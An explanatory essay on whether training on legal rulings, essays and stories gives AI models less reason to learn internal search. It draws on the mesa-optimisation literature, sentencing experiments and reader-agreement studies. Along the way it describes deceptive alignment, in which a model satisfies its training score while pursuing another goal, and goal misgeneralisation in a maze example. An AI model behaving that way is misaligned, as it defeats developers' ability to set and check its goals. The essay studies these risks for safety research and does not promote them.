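# Tasks with many acceptable answers: do legal rulings, essays and stories put less pressure on AI systems to learn internal search?

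## What is the argument, and where does it come from?

AI systems learn from tasks that differ in how many good answers they have. A chess puzzle often has exactly one. In one of the highest-rated puzzles on the chess site Lichess, White is already down a bishop or a knight, and the only winning move is a quiet one, bishop to a4, which threatens checkmate on d7. Capturing a knight on f6 instead is a mistake. A request for a short story about a lighthouse keeper has many good answers. The keeper can drown, marry or spend the whole story repairing a lamp, and a reasonable reader could be content with any of these. Essays and legal rulings look more like the story than the puzzle.

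One argument in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it, builds on this difference. It claims that training on tasks with many acceptable answers rewards answers that are good enough and gives little extra reward for the best one. Such training therefore puts less pressure on an AI system to develop internal search, a process that compares candidate answers against a goal represented inside the system. No single published text appears to state the whole argument. It is a reconstruction based on a 2019 paper, a comment thread under the paper's online version, and an older idea from decision theory called satisficing, which means looking for an option until one meets a set standard and then stopping.

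A *judgement task* is a task whose result someone assesses by judgement, without a fixed answer key, such as writing a legal ruling, essay or story. The *acceptable set* for a prompt is all the answers the grader would accept. A task has a *sharp optimum* when one or very few answers are clearly better than all the rest.

### Training and reward

A modern AI model is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers choose a score and a procedure that automatically changes the parameters to improve it. The usual procedure, gradient descent, works out which small change to each parameter would improve the score, makes all those changes at once, and repeats this many times.

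Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are trained in stages. During pretraining, the score measures how well the model predicts the next piece of text in a vast collection of human writing. Post-training then refines the model for particular tasks. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of that year's International AI Safety Report, improvements in capability are increasingly concentrated in this later phase. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, a grader (a person, a program or another model) gives it a number called the reward, and the training procedure makes highly rewarded kinds of answer more likely.

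The word "reward" misleadingly suggests a treat that the model hopes for. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* proposes "cognition-updater" as a more neutral name. In its example, a person presses a button whenever an AI system puts a piece of trash in a trash can. Each press strengthens whatever computation led to the act, even if the system has no concept of the button. That computation may be as simple as a rule to grab any trash near the centre of the camera's view. A stored rule or pattern like this, which produces an action without comparing alternatives, is a *heuristic*.

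### Optimisers, base and mesa

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) considered whether training could also produce something more deliberate than a bundle of heuristics. Their paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, supplied the vocabulary that later writers use. It defines an *optimiser* as a system that searches internally through a space of options (such as outputs, plans or strategies) for those that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents.

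Gradient descent fits the definition because it searches through possible parameter settings for ones that improve the training score. Hubinger and colleagues call it the *base optimiser*, and they call its criterion the base objective. Sometimes the trained model fits the definition too, which makes it a *mesa-optimiser*. The criterion it uses to choose among its own options is its mesa-objective. ("Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", so it refers to the level below.) The term "mesa-optimiser" describes the whole network when the algorithm it runs is a search, not a small agent inside the network.

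The definition depends on a system's internal structure, so good results alone cannot establish that a system meets it. The 2019 paper illustrates this with a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very reliably but runs no search, because its designer did the searching. The same distinction applies to two models that write bail rulings. One has learned that a first offence plus a fixed address goes with release on conditions, and writes its ruling from that pattern. The other internally drafts release, detention and release with a surety, estimates how well each draft would satisfy some standard, and writes out the best one. Both could produce identical rulings, but only the second performs *internal search*, which means generating and comparing candidate answers or plans inside the model before committing to one.

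Some cases are borderline. Vlad Mikulik, who co-wrote the paper, asked Hubinger whether a bag of heuristics counts as an optimizer if it systematically brings about good outcomes (the exchange is in *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*). Hubinger replied that he meant something that mechanistically implements search, so a bag of heuristics probably would not count unless the heuristics were guiding a planning process. He thought humans probably do count, but are far from central examples. The 2019 paper acknowledges that there is no general and precise definition of "optimizer", which makes it hard to say whether any given network is one.

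The leading chess and Go programs in 2019 used search procedures that programmers had written by hand, and learned through training how to judge positions. Mesa-optimisation concerns search that a system learns during training because it helps with the task. Search helps more with some tasks than with others. Simple rules give perfect play at tic-tac-toe, so a system can master the game without learning to search. Hubinger and colleagues suspected that a network playing strong chess without a hand-written search procedure would have to learn something like one.

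### Why it matters whether a model searches

If a model searches, its behaviour depends on what it is searching for, and training does not set that directly. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger distinguished outer alignment, which means making the training score match what people want, from inner alignment, which means making the objective the model pursues match the training score.

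A toy case in the 2019 paper shows how the second match can fail. An agent learns to navigate mazes and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Every door in training is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in every training maze. In new mazes with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, an agent that learned the second objective will still navigate competently, but to the red objects instead of the doors.

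The paper's larger analogy is to biological evolution, which the paper offers as an illustration that probably would not survive intense scrutiny. Evolution selects for the spread of genes. Plants carry out responses that evolution has already tuned, whereas humans plan in pursuit of their own goals, and some plan not to have children. Two features of search make such a mismatch more worrying than an ordinary malfunction. A searching system may take extreme actions, far outside anything its developers intended, if those actions score highest on its own objective. A capable enough system might also work out what the training score measures and satisfy it as a means to some other end, which the paper calls deceptive alignment.

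Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted that search deserves this much attention. He told Mikulik that the risk requires only a system whose abilities carry over to new situations while its objective does not, however the system works inside. Shah distinguished three kinds of model: one that goes wrong in new situations in any way, one that can sensibly be described as pursuing the wrong goal, and one that literally contains a search algorithm, a model of the world and an explicit objective. He worried about the second kind and thought readers of the 2019 paper had focused on the third. Mikulik largely agreed. He was willing to drop the claim that trained agents are well described as optimisers, but kept the claim that their goals will in general differ from the reward.

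Showing that judgement tasks put little pressure on a model to learn search would not remove Shah's main worry. A model trained on those tasks could still learn heuristics that together amount to pursuing something its developers never wanted.

### Rulings and fiction in the 2019 comments

The paper also appeared as a series of five forum posts. The second, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues' *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, discusses which tasks and training methods make mesa-optimisers more likely. In one paragraph, they argue that because people often act as optimisers, a model that reasons about people will probably have to reason about optimisation. They suggest that a system that can do this can probably use the same machinery to do its own optimising. For example, they write, predicting what people do might require running a process similar to human judgement, including internal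 motives for choosing one thing over another.

One reader questioned the reuse claim by applying it to other subjects. A system that can reason about photosynthesis does not gain the ability to photosynthesise, and a system that can reason about arithmetic may be able to do sums, though perhaps with different machinery. The reader allowed that optimisation might be an exception because it is so generic. Another reader objected that a model which uses optimisation machinery, partly to predict other agents and partly to make plans, contains an optimiser, which is different from being one.

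In reply, Mikulik conceded that the paragraph "annoyingly conflates two senses of human modelling". A model might simulate human judgement as an outside source of information, much as a negotiator imagines the other side's next offer. Or the learned algorithm might become a human-like reasoner with human-like goals, because that is a good way to approximate the output of human-like reasoning. The post's example was based only on the second possibility, in which the model would be a mesa-optimiser to the degree that a goal-directed, human-like reasoner is one. He was not sure how likely this second possibility was.

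Shah then asked whether the example assumed that the base objective was to predict human behaviour, and so did not apply to most objectives. Mikulik agreed that it probably did not apply to most, but thought it was more likely to apply the closer a task came to something distinctly human. He found this not implausible for judgements in criminal court cases and for writing fiction. He called it a "pretty speculative argument, even for this sequence".

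The 2019 exchange mentions rulings and stories only as two examples in one sentence of a forum comment, with a warning attached. It is still a useful starting point, because it suggests that a mesa-optimiser is *more* likely than usual on these tasks, whereas the argument from many acceptable answers implies that one is less likely. The two do not flatly contradict each other, because Mikulik's suggestion rests on the model's examples coming from people who reason towards goals, while the argument from many acceptable answers rests on what the grader will accept. A language model is typically trained to imitate human examples and then rewarded for outputs the grader accepts, so it might learn to search through imitation even though the later rewards do nothing to encourage it.

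### The argument in five premises

Set out in order, the counter-argument goes like this. The last premise is also its conclusion.

1. Judgement tasks have large acceptable sets. For a given prompt, a great many different rulings, essays or stories would satisfy the grader.
2. Training rewards any acceptable answer about equally.
3. So training has to do little selecting to get the model's answers into the acceptable set.
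4. Where a task calls for little selection, heuristics are sufficient.
5. So internal search is less likely to develop in training on judgement tasks than in training on tasks with sharp optima.

"Selection" here means that training favours one kind of model or answer over another because it earns more reward, and *selection pressure* is the strength of that favouring. Suppose a pretrained model already writes a passable lighthouse story six times out of ten. The reward distinguishes the six passable stories from the four failures but doesn't rank the six. A variant of the model that internally sketches twenty plots and picks the most moving one earns the same for a passing story as a variant that uses the first serviceable plot. The variant that searches can earn more only by failing less often, and a few good habits, such as finishing the story and keeping the names straight, may prevent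 most failures more easily. On the chess puzzle, a habit such as "capture when you can" earns nothing. If no simple pattern points to the bishop move, training rewards whatever process can look ahead and find it.

The premises can fail separately. Whether many answers are acceptable depends on the graders, which may be judges, teachers, readers or programs that stand in for them. Whether all acceptable answers earn equal reward depends on how developers design training. If a developer rewards the model for beating another answer, this premise fails, however many answers would be acceptable. The step to "little selection" depends on what the set of acceptable answers is compared with. There are countless good stories, but they are a tiny fraction of all possible strings of words, and a randomly initialised network will not produce one by chance. The claim that heuristics suffice concerns learning,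 and the number of acceptable answers can be a misleading guide to it, because a thousand versions of a ruling may be acceptable and each may still require a good deal of skill.

Even granting all of that, the conclusion is only that search is less likely on these tasks than on others, other things equal. Getting there from "heuristics are enough" also requires assuming that training tends not to build what a task doesn't require. The argument removes a reason for systems to learn search, which is weaker than giving a reason for them not to learn it.

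### The nearest published relatives

Parts of the argument have appeared in print. The idea behind "little selection" goes back to the 2019 paper, in which Hubinger and colleagues hypothesise that any guaranteed level of performance takes some minimum amount of optimisation, which either the base optimiser or the learned model can supply. A lower bar would presumably leave less for either to do. But they do not draw that conclusion for tasks with many good answers. They argue that learned search is favoured chiefly by variety in the task's instances, which they illustrate with a toy model, and by the advantage of compact solutions. Later restatements give similar reasons. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on governing groups of AI systems, lists compression, diverse environments, and tasks that call for planning or strategic reasoning as pressures that make mesa-optimisation likely, but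 does not list the number of acceptable answers as a factor. By those criteria, legal rulings could even favour learned search, since every case is different and some need strategy.

Commenters on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* had already disputed the premise that heuristics can suffice. One argued that heuristics alone could reach any level of performance, given a large enough model and enough training. Another replied with an invented game. Two players take turns adding A or B to a string, and after each turn the scrambling function SHA-256 replaces the string with a code that looks random. After ten turns, the first binary digit of the code decides the winner. There seems to be no rule of thumb for choosing a letter, so a player has to try the possibilities. The first commenter accepted the point and limited the claim to "realistic" tasks, but admitted having no definition of them.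 Writing fiction is very different from this game, because fiction is full of patterns that a model can learn and reuse.

In a separate discussion, Mikulik expected that very simple policies could work without search, and that tasks requiring more complicated policies would need more of it. He then doubted whether the evidence supported this. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, systems that played the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2, did well in fairly complex settings with no explicit search built in, and nobody could say whether they had learned to search internally. His criterion is the complexity of the policy, which is different from the number of acceptable answers, although writing a novel involves both a complex policy and many acceptable answers.

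The middle premises most closely resemble Carlsmith's (2023) discussion of "slack" in *On “slack” in training (Section 1.5 of “Scheming AIs”)*. He uses the word for the room that training leaves for behaviour that earns less than the maximum reward. He compares a low-slack process to a financial firm that immediately fires anyone who falls behind, and a high-slack process to a firm where employees need to bring in some profit only now and then. He was unsure whether the notion could be made much more precise, or whether it would mislead.

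Slack in training is different from having many acceptable answers, as one of Carlsmith's examples shows. Suppose a model is rewarded for collecting gold coins in a world where coins are the only gold things. A model whose goal is coins and a model whose goal is anything gold get the same reward, so training doesn't favour either one, however hard it pushes for the maximum. The argument about judgement tasks mostly describes ties of this sort, because many stories earn full marks and even training with no slack would not favour one over another. Slack would add to the effect by also tolerating stories that fall short. Carlsmith leaned towards wanting less slack, because more of it means less certainty about what kind of model training produces, and he thought it wishful to count on that uncertainty resolving in a welcome direction. The same caution applies when the uncertainty comes from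 ties between equally rewarded answers.

Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, reaches a similar conclusion on quite different grounds. Vendrov argues that search uses computation and memory that a network of fixed size could use to run a better policy directly, so gradient descent will mostly favour something else, perhaps a diffuse bundle of heuristics. Vendrov uses "search" in a narrow sense, close to the one used above, to mean evaluating a number of candidates and returning the best. Commenters objected that the word properly covers any general method of solving problems, including the way people work through subproblems and analogies while evaluating few complete solutions. Under that broader definition, much more of what a model does when it writes a story could count as search.

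Vendrov makes an exception for domains with few exploitable regularities, such as randomised mazes, where no shortcuts exist and a model may well learn to search. This makes the five-premise argument harder to test, because stories and rulings have many regularities as well as many acceptable answers. If models trained on them did not search, the number of acceptable answers might be the reason, but Vendrov's account would predict the same result from the regularities alone. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a task with many acceptable answers and few regularities, or one with a single right answer that a model could find using familiar patterns.

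## Do legal rulings, essays and stories really have many acceptable answers?

The argument assumes that judgement tasks have many acceptable answers. Chess puzzles do too, if each wording counts as a separate answer. A solver can write the winning move as "Ba4", as "bishop to a4" or as a paragraph about the threat on d7, and a sensible grader would accept any of these, even though only one move is acceptable. The premise therefore separates rulings and stories from chess puzzles only if their acceptable answers differ in more than wording.

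The premise therefore requires acceptable answers that differ in substance. In a ruling, the substance is mostly the verdict and the accompanying order. In an essay, it is the thesis and the argument for it. Stories are harder to divide this way because word choice is a large part of what readers judge. Still, a story in which the keeper drowns clearly differs in substance from one in which the keeper marries.

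### Hart and Dworkin on hard cases

Legal philosophers have argued for decades about whether a judge can be legally free to choose between two verdicts. H. L. A. Hart thought so. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he discusses a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart called this uncertainty about borderline cases the "open texture" of rules, and he thought careful drafting could not remove it. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, so they have not decided what they want in the cases they failed to foresee. Whoever banned vehicles had decided that quiet matters more than letting cars in, but had never weighed quiet against a child's pleasure in a toy car.

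A judge deciding about the toy car has to ask whether it is enough like the clear cases in the respects that matter. Hart thought the answer could be reasoned and defensible and still be "in effect a choice". According to Dajović's *Hartʼs judicial discretion revisited*, Hart had argued in a 1956 lecture, "Discretion", that discretion is rational and partly constrained by law, but that rules and principles will not always yield a single right answer. He also said that rules work smoothly over the great mass of ordinary cases, so on his account most disputes have one acceptable verdict and only the difficult minority have more.

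Ronald Dworkin argued that even the difficult minority of legal cases rarely have more than one right answer. Dworkin (1978), in *No Right Answer?*, imagines a statute that makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid. Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, Tim backs out, and Tom sues. The community is split on whether signing on a Sunday is sacrilegious, and hardly any of the legislators had thought about it. Dworkin rejects the inference that the question therefore has no right answer and the judge may decide either way.

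Dworkin's reply begins with how lawyers use a concept like "valid contract". A judge has a duty to enforce a valid contract and a duty not to enforce an invalid one. Lawyers don't treat "valid" and "invalid" as leaving a gap between them, though a legal system could add a middle category, for example by letting judges decide as they think best whenever one party is between 16 and 20 years old. Controversy doesn't show that a question has no answer, either. Historians disagree about whether Richard III murdered the princes in the Tower, but there is still a fact about whether he did.

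Dworkin uses an invented game to explore what could make a legal answer right when nobody can prove it. In the game, scholars discuss David Copperfield as if he were a real person. Under strict rules, they may assert only what Dickens wrote or what follows from it, so many questions about David have no answer. Under looser rules, a claim counts as true if it fits the established facts better than its denial does, because it better explains why David acted as he did. Most interesting questions then have an answer, even if competent players disagree on it. A few still have none, such as whether David had type A blood, because nothing in the novel bears on it.

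Dworkin thought law was like the looser game. He held that a legal claim is right if it follows from the best justification of the settled law, judged by how much of that law it fits and how good it is as political morality. He expected two justifications to tie so rarely in a developed legal system, with thousands of settled rules, that a real tie would be "exotic". He conceded one large exception. When a statute sets a sentence of three to five years, the judge has no duty to choose any particular point in the range.

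A model's training depends more on what the grader does than on who is right about the nature of law. Dworkin's right answer may be impossible to demonstrate, so two graders who agree with him that only one verdict is correct could still disagree about the ruling on Tom's contract, with one passing it and the other failing it. A grader who agrees with Hart might pass either verdict if the reasons were good. The same case could therefore have one acceptable verdict or two, depending on the grader's philosophy.

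### How appeal courts define an acceptable range

Appeal courts have had to settle this in practice, because they need to know when they may overturn a decision they would not have made themselves. In the United States, the rule depends on the kind of question. On a pure question of law, such as what "sacrilegious" means in the statute, the appeal court decides afresh, without deferring to the trial judge. It overturns a trial judge's finding of fact only if the finding is clearly wrong. Where the law leaves a matter to the judge's discretion, as with many rulings on scheduling, evidence and sentence, the appeal court overturns the ruling only for "abuse of discretion". A judge abuses discretion by applying the wrong legal test, relying on a clearly mistaken fact or choosing something outside the range of reasonable options.

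*Gall v. United States*, a 2007 Supreme Court case, shows how much room judges can have in choosing a sentence. Brian Gall had joined a drug-selling conspiracy as a student and later left it. The advisory federal guidelines recommended 30 to 37 months in prison, but the trial judge gave him 36 months of probation. An appeals court overturned the sentence as too far from the guidelines. The Supreme Court restored it and held that appeals judges may not reverse a sentence just because they would reasonably have chosen a different one.

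Canadian courts use a similar idea when they review the decisions of government agencies and tribunals. In *Dunsmuir v. New Brunswick* (2008), the Supreme Court described a reasonable decision as one within a range of acceptable outcomes that the facts and the law can support. This is very close to the definition of an acceptable set, and it covers outcomes as well as wordings.

Only some legal rulings have many acceptable answers. A judge may have many acceptable options when sentencing a defendant or scheduling a case. But an appeal court usually accepts only one interpretation of a statute, even if the lower court had good reasons for choosing another.

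### Fifty judges and twenty identical files

The premise that these tasks have many acceptable answers should hold best for sentencing, where it has had an unusually direct test. *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974) reports an experiment with the federal trial judges of New York, Connecticut and Vermont. All 43 active judges and 7 senior judges took part. Over six weeks, every judge received the same set of about thirty presentence reports, the files that probation officers prepare on convicted defendants, and wrote down a sentence for each. Earlier studies had compared different judges in different cases, so researchers had to guess how much of the variation came from the cases.

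The main results come from twenty real files, which the researchers chose to represent the courts' normal business and edited to hide identities. In an extortion case, sentences ranged from 3 years in prison to 20 years plus a $65,000 fine, with a median of 10 years plus $50,000. Of the 45 judges whose sentences the researchers could rank, 12 gave 15 years or more, and another 12 gave 8 years with a $20,000 fine or less. In a bank robbery case, sentences ranged from 5 to 18 years. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed on whether the defendant should go to prison at all. They still disagreed in 12 cases after the researchers set aside the most extreme sentences at either end.

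No real person would serve these sentences, so the judges may have taken less care than usual, which would exaggerate the spread. But every judge read an identical report, whereas probation officers write up similar defendants differently, which would add to the spread in real courts. Partridge and Eldridge discussed these weaknesses and concluded that the results were a reasonably good approximation of what happened in court. Experience on the bench made no visible difference. Nearly all the judges were relatively severe in some cases and relatively lenient in others, and the researchers found no pattern that explained when.

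The researchers left unlawful sentences out of the rankings, so in one sense all 45 ranked sentences in the extortion case were acceptable answers. But Partridge and Eldridge called the spread "disparity", which they defined as a departure from the principle that a sentence should not depend on which judge a defendant gets. The judge who gave 20 years presumably did not think 3 years was equally acceptable.

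A wide spread of answers can mean that graders disagree about which answer is right, or that they agree several answers are fine. The argument depends on the second. Suppose 30 of 45 judges would send a defendant to prison and 15 would give probation, and one of them, picked at random, passes or fails a model's ruling. If each judge passes only the outcome they would have chosen, a prison sentence passes two times in three and probation one time in three, so training will push the model towards prison. If all 45 judges think either outcome is reasonable, both pass every time, and training doesn't push the model towards either.

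Disagreement among judges could even make a narrow range of prison sentences score best. If each judge in the extortion case accepted only sentences near his or her own, a sentence of about 10 years would probably satisfy more judges than one of 3 or 20. A model could score higher by learning to predict what judges in the middle would choose, which is a demanding task with a fairly narrow target.

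Lawmakers can also directly reduce the number of acceptable rulings. Federal sentencing guidelines took effect in November 1987, and according to *Interjudge Sentence Disparity*, they confined judges to a narrow range in each case and limited departures from it. The guidelines were binding until the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005. TRAC's *Surprising Judge-to-Judge Variations*, based on hundreds of thousands of court and government records, still found large differences between judges. These differences are between averages for different defendants, so they are weaker evidence about any one case than the 1974 experiment.

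### How far readers agree about essays and stories

For essays, the evidence comes from how far markers agree. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three readers marked the same 30 Korean essays, six by students and 24 by four language models. All three readers gave the students a lower average total score than every model, though the gap ranged from 9.33 to 31.33 points depending on the reader and the model. They agreed less about creativity and natural phrasing than about the total score. The student essays got 8 of a possible 18 positive ratings for creative content, and since 8 isn't a multiple of three, the readers must have disagreed about at least one essay.

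The study also shows that the way graders' marks are combined can change which essays rank higher. On creative expression, the students' essays earned one more positive rating overall than those of the model Qwen2. But a majority of readers rated two of Qwen2's essays positively, and only one of the students'. Which set of essays a training run favoured would therefore depend on whether it added up ratings or took majority votes. The study had only thirty essays and three readers, and another panel might reverse such small differences.

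Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) report a larger experiment on fiction in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. Trained writers and AI models each wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors. The readers were 28 people trained in leading American creative-writing programmes and 516 college-educated general readers. They compared one human and one AI excerpt at a time, without knowing which was which, and chose the better one.

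The researchers measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when readers agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. When the AI models worked from instructions and examples alone, the trained readers' kappa for writing quality was 0.41. It rose to 0.67 when the researchers used a model with extra training on the chosen author's complete works. For general readers, the figures were 0.08 and 0.12. If each option won half the time, a kappa of 0.41 would mean roughly that two readers agreed on 70% of pairs, 0.67 would mean about 83%, and 0.08 about 54%, only slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

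*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) helps explain why the experts agreed. They often gave similar reasons for their choices, such as the narrator's point of view and precise observations of a character's motives, while lay judges more often called a passage moving or beautiful. The experts seem to share a standard that general readers lack, or at least don't apply.

The low agreement among general readers is ambiguous in the same way as the judges' sentences. Readers had to pick one excerpt from each pair, even if they thought both were good. A reader who liked them equally would choose more or less at random, while a reader with strong but unusual tastes would choose firmly and differently from everyone else. Both kinds of reader would move kappa towards zero, but only the first would be evidence for the premise. General readers did have some shared taste. When the AI models worked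 from instructions alone, general readers as a whole favoured the AI excerpts for quality, while trained readers strongly favoured the human ones.

Ratings of single stories give a different view, because readers can score two stories equally. In *Evaluation Framework for AI Creativity* (2026), readers largely agreed about stories that averaged above 5.5 and disagreed much more about those between 3.5 and 5.5. A story that averaged around 4.5 had often divided readers rather than struck them all as mediocre. This is partly arithmetic, since a story's average can be near the top of the scale only if almost everyone rates it highly. But the same tendency appears in *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (2025), where literary experts agreed most about two very short stories by an expert author and less about stories by an emerging one.

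Some researchers think that better instructions or more careful markers will not remove this kind of disagreement. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026), which reviews earlier work on creative writing as well as product ideas, treats it as a structural property of creative evaluation, not as noise. If so, stories that every reader would call acceptable may be much rarer than stories that at least one reader would call acceptable.

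Stories still fit the premise better than rulings do. Nothing in these experiments suggests that a prompt has a single best plot, and several very different stories could all score above 5.5. But the results count against the idea that readers see all acceptable stories as equal, because trained readers have fairly consistent views on which of two competent passages is better. Whether a model gains anything from writing the better passage depends on how the AI graders used in training score writing.

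### When many conditions have to hold together

A standard can be hard to meet even if it allows many answers or nobody can write it down exactly. In *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to build small interactive web applications. Any number of layouts and programs can satisfy a request for one of these. But the application must arrive in the right format, contain no coding errors, run, and meet every item on a list of requirements, such as opening a panel when the user clicks. The model's pass rate on one test of such applications rose from about 27% before reinforcement learning to 41.25% after it, so the trained model still failed more often than not.

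Standards that are hard to put into words can be strict as well. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 317 million real judgements of texts, including editors' selections, prizes and readers' votes. They compared how well written criteria predicted these judgements with how well a model trained directly on the texts did. Written criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in law, journalism, mathematics and coding, and between 61% and 85% in creative writing, humour and academic peer review. The legal texts were documents such as patents and public comments on regulations, not court rulings. Many people still share the preferences that written criteria miss, so a story can fail for a reason that most readers would recognise but few could explain.

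Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, found something similar when they looked for concepts, such as "comic voice", that one language model could not convey to another in words. People showed moderate to high agreement on 76% of the concepts that the models struggled with.

A ruling has to meet a particularly long list of conditions, as Dworkin's Sunday contract can illustrate. Suppose a model writes 10,000 different drafts of a judgment in Tom's case, half enforcing the contract and half refusing to. Suppose also that in the one binding precedent, a higher court refused to enforce a contract to sell stolen altar silver because what the parties had agreed to do was sacrilegious. The grader checks six conditions in turn and throws out every draft that fails. The numbers below are invented.

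| Condition | A draft that fails | Drafts left |
|---|---|---|
| It gets the facts right | Has Tim suing Tom | 8,000 |
| It applies the statute as written | Treats the statute as a ban on all Sunday business | 5,000 |
| It deals with the earlier decision | Never mentions the altar silver | 1,500 |
| It answers the losing side's best argument | Ignores the point that the statute gives no definition of "sacrilegious" | 700 |
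| Its verdict follows from its reasons | Argues that only the purpose of a contract matters, then strikes this one down for its date | 500 |
| It makes an order the court has power to make | Sends Tim to prison for breach of contract | 400 |

Of the 400 drafts left, suppose 300 enforce the contract and 100 refuse. A refusal is harder to write well because the earlier decision depended on what the parties had agreed to do, and the draft has to explain why the day of signing can matter too. There are hundreds of acceptable rulings, and they include both verdicts, but 96% of the drafts have failed.

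Counting more wordings would not change the share of drafts that are acceptable. If every draft came in a thousand harmless paraphrases, 400,000 out of ten million rulings would be acceptable, which is still 4%. How much training has to change the model depends on that share.

Meeting all six conditions together is also harder than meeting any one of them. A writer who met each condition 80% of the time, independently, would meet all six only about 26% of the time. In practice the conditions are correlated, because someone who has read the file and the earlier decision carefully will tend to meet several at once. This correlation helps a model that has learned the habits of careful legal writing, and benefiting from it does not obviously require the model to compare alternative rulings.

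A single change to the law could rule out a verdict. If the higher court had held that the day of signing can never make a contract sacrilegious, all 100 drafts against enforcement would fail, leaving 300 wordings of one verdict. The case would then be like the chess puzzle, with a single right answer that can be expressed in many ways. Dworkin would say the case already had a single right answer, because one of the two verdicts must rest on a better justification of the existing law. A grader who could reliably identify that verdict would in effect be applying a seventh condition.

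Stories have no statute or precedent to fit, and their writers make up the facts. Almost any opening is acceptable, but each sentence adds facts that later sentences have to respect, so by the last page the writer has ruled out most endings. If a lighthouse keeper is alone on his rock in the first paragraph, someone has to arrive by boat before he can marry. If his lamp breaks in a storm, any ship he guides home the next night needs another light to steer by.

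## How much selection is left when many answers pass?

In the invented case of the Sunday contract, 400 of the model's 10,000 drafts passed. Halving 10,000 four times leaves 625, and a fifth halving leaves about 312, so narrowing the drafts to the 400 acceptable ones takes about 4.6 halvings. Counting halvings is one way to check the argument's third premise, that training on judgement tasks involves little selection.

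*Bits of selection* count the halvings needed to narrow a starting range of answers to the acceptable ones. If a share p of the starting range is acceptable, that takes log₂(1/p) bits. A share of one half takes one bit, a quarter takes two, and one in a thousand takes about ten. The idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he proposed ranking all possible outcomes by preference, finding the share at least as good as the one achieved, and converting that share into bits.

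Hubinger and colleagues used this measure for their hypothesis about minimum optimisation, but they counted halvings of a space of policies (whole ways of behaving) rather than of single answers. Training cannot distinguish between the policies that remain after a given number of halvings. Training is sufficient when even the worst of these policies reaches the required level.

### A huge number can be a tiny share

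Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ texts of 1,000 tokens. If 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of these are acceptable stories about a lighthouse keeper, then only one text in 10³⁶⁹⁹ is acceptable. Finding one among random strings takes about 12,300 bits of selection, compared with 5 bits for finding the single winning move among 32 legal chess moves.

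Reinforcement learning on stories starts from a pretrained model that already writes sentences, not from random strings. If half of the model's stories pass, only one bit of selection is left, even though the grader and the set of acceptable stories are the same as before.

The figure for chess also depends on the starting point. Five bits is the figure for a player who picks legal moves at random. A model that has read thousands of games might find the winning move half the time, which leaves one bit. A model with a strong habit of capturing knights might find it once in 1,000 tries, which leaves about ten bits, more than for the random player.

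The starting model therefore matters more than the task. Replacing random text with a pretrained model reduced the selection needed for the story by more than 12,000 bits, while the Sunday contract and the chess puzzle, at 4.6 and 5 bits, differ by only 0.4. Yudkowsky made a related point about people. They judge a solution relative to what a human mind can already do, so they give little credit for one that seems obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee would find it very hard.

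Adding acceptable answers reduces the selection needed only if the model sometimes gives those answers. Accepting rulings in Latin verse would greatly enlarge the set of acceptable answers, but a model that never writes Latin verse would pass no more often. The selection needed therefore depends on the *pass rate*, the share of the model's sampled answers that the grader accepts.

The third premise is therefore often true of post-training, but mainly because most of the selection already happened during pretraining, when the model may also have learned to search.

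### What gradient descent halves

Gradient descent moves one set of parameters in small steps, so it doesn't literally halve a search space. A reader of the online version of the 2019 paper found the measure confusing for this reason and asked how many times gradient descent halves the space. The reader suggested comparing the whole space of parameter settings with the part that reaches the same score, but admitted that "size" is an awkward notion for a continuous space.

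In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated a size of this kind for Pythia 31M, a small language model. Developers set a network's parameters at random before training. Scherlis and Belrose estimated the chance that this random draw would produce a network that behaves almost exactly like the trained one. The chance was about 1 in 10^360,000,000 (a 1 followed by 360 million zeros), which is roughly 1.2 billion halvings.

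That number counts only near-copies of one trained model. Networks that predict text equally well in other ways would also score well in training, so selecting for good performance alone must take fewer bits. The method also tends to underestimate the size of the region of near-copies, which inflates the number of bits. Still, the estimate shows that the amount of selection can be quantified, and that for pretraining it is very large.

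Bits of selection can be defined exactly for the answers to a single prompt. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) analyses training with a *pass/fail reward*, which is the same for every acceptable answer. He uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, to measure how far training moves a model's answers. The smallest change that makes every answer pass is log(1/p), where p is the original pass rate. With a base-two logarithm, this is the number of bits of selection. Training that makes only this change removes the failing answers and keeps the passing ones in their original proportions.

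Dymetman's formula also covers partial improvement. Raising a pass rate from 50% to 90% takes at least half a bit, and raising it from 4% to 90% takes at least 3.7 bits.

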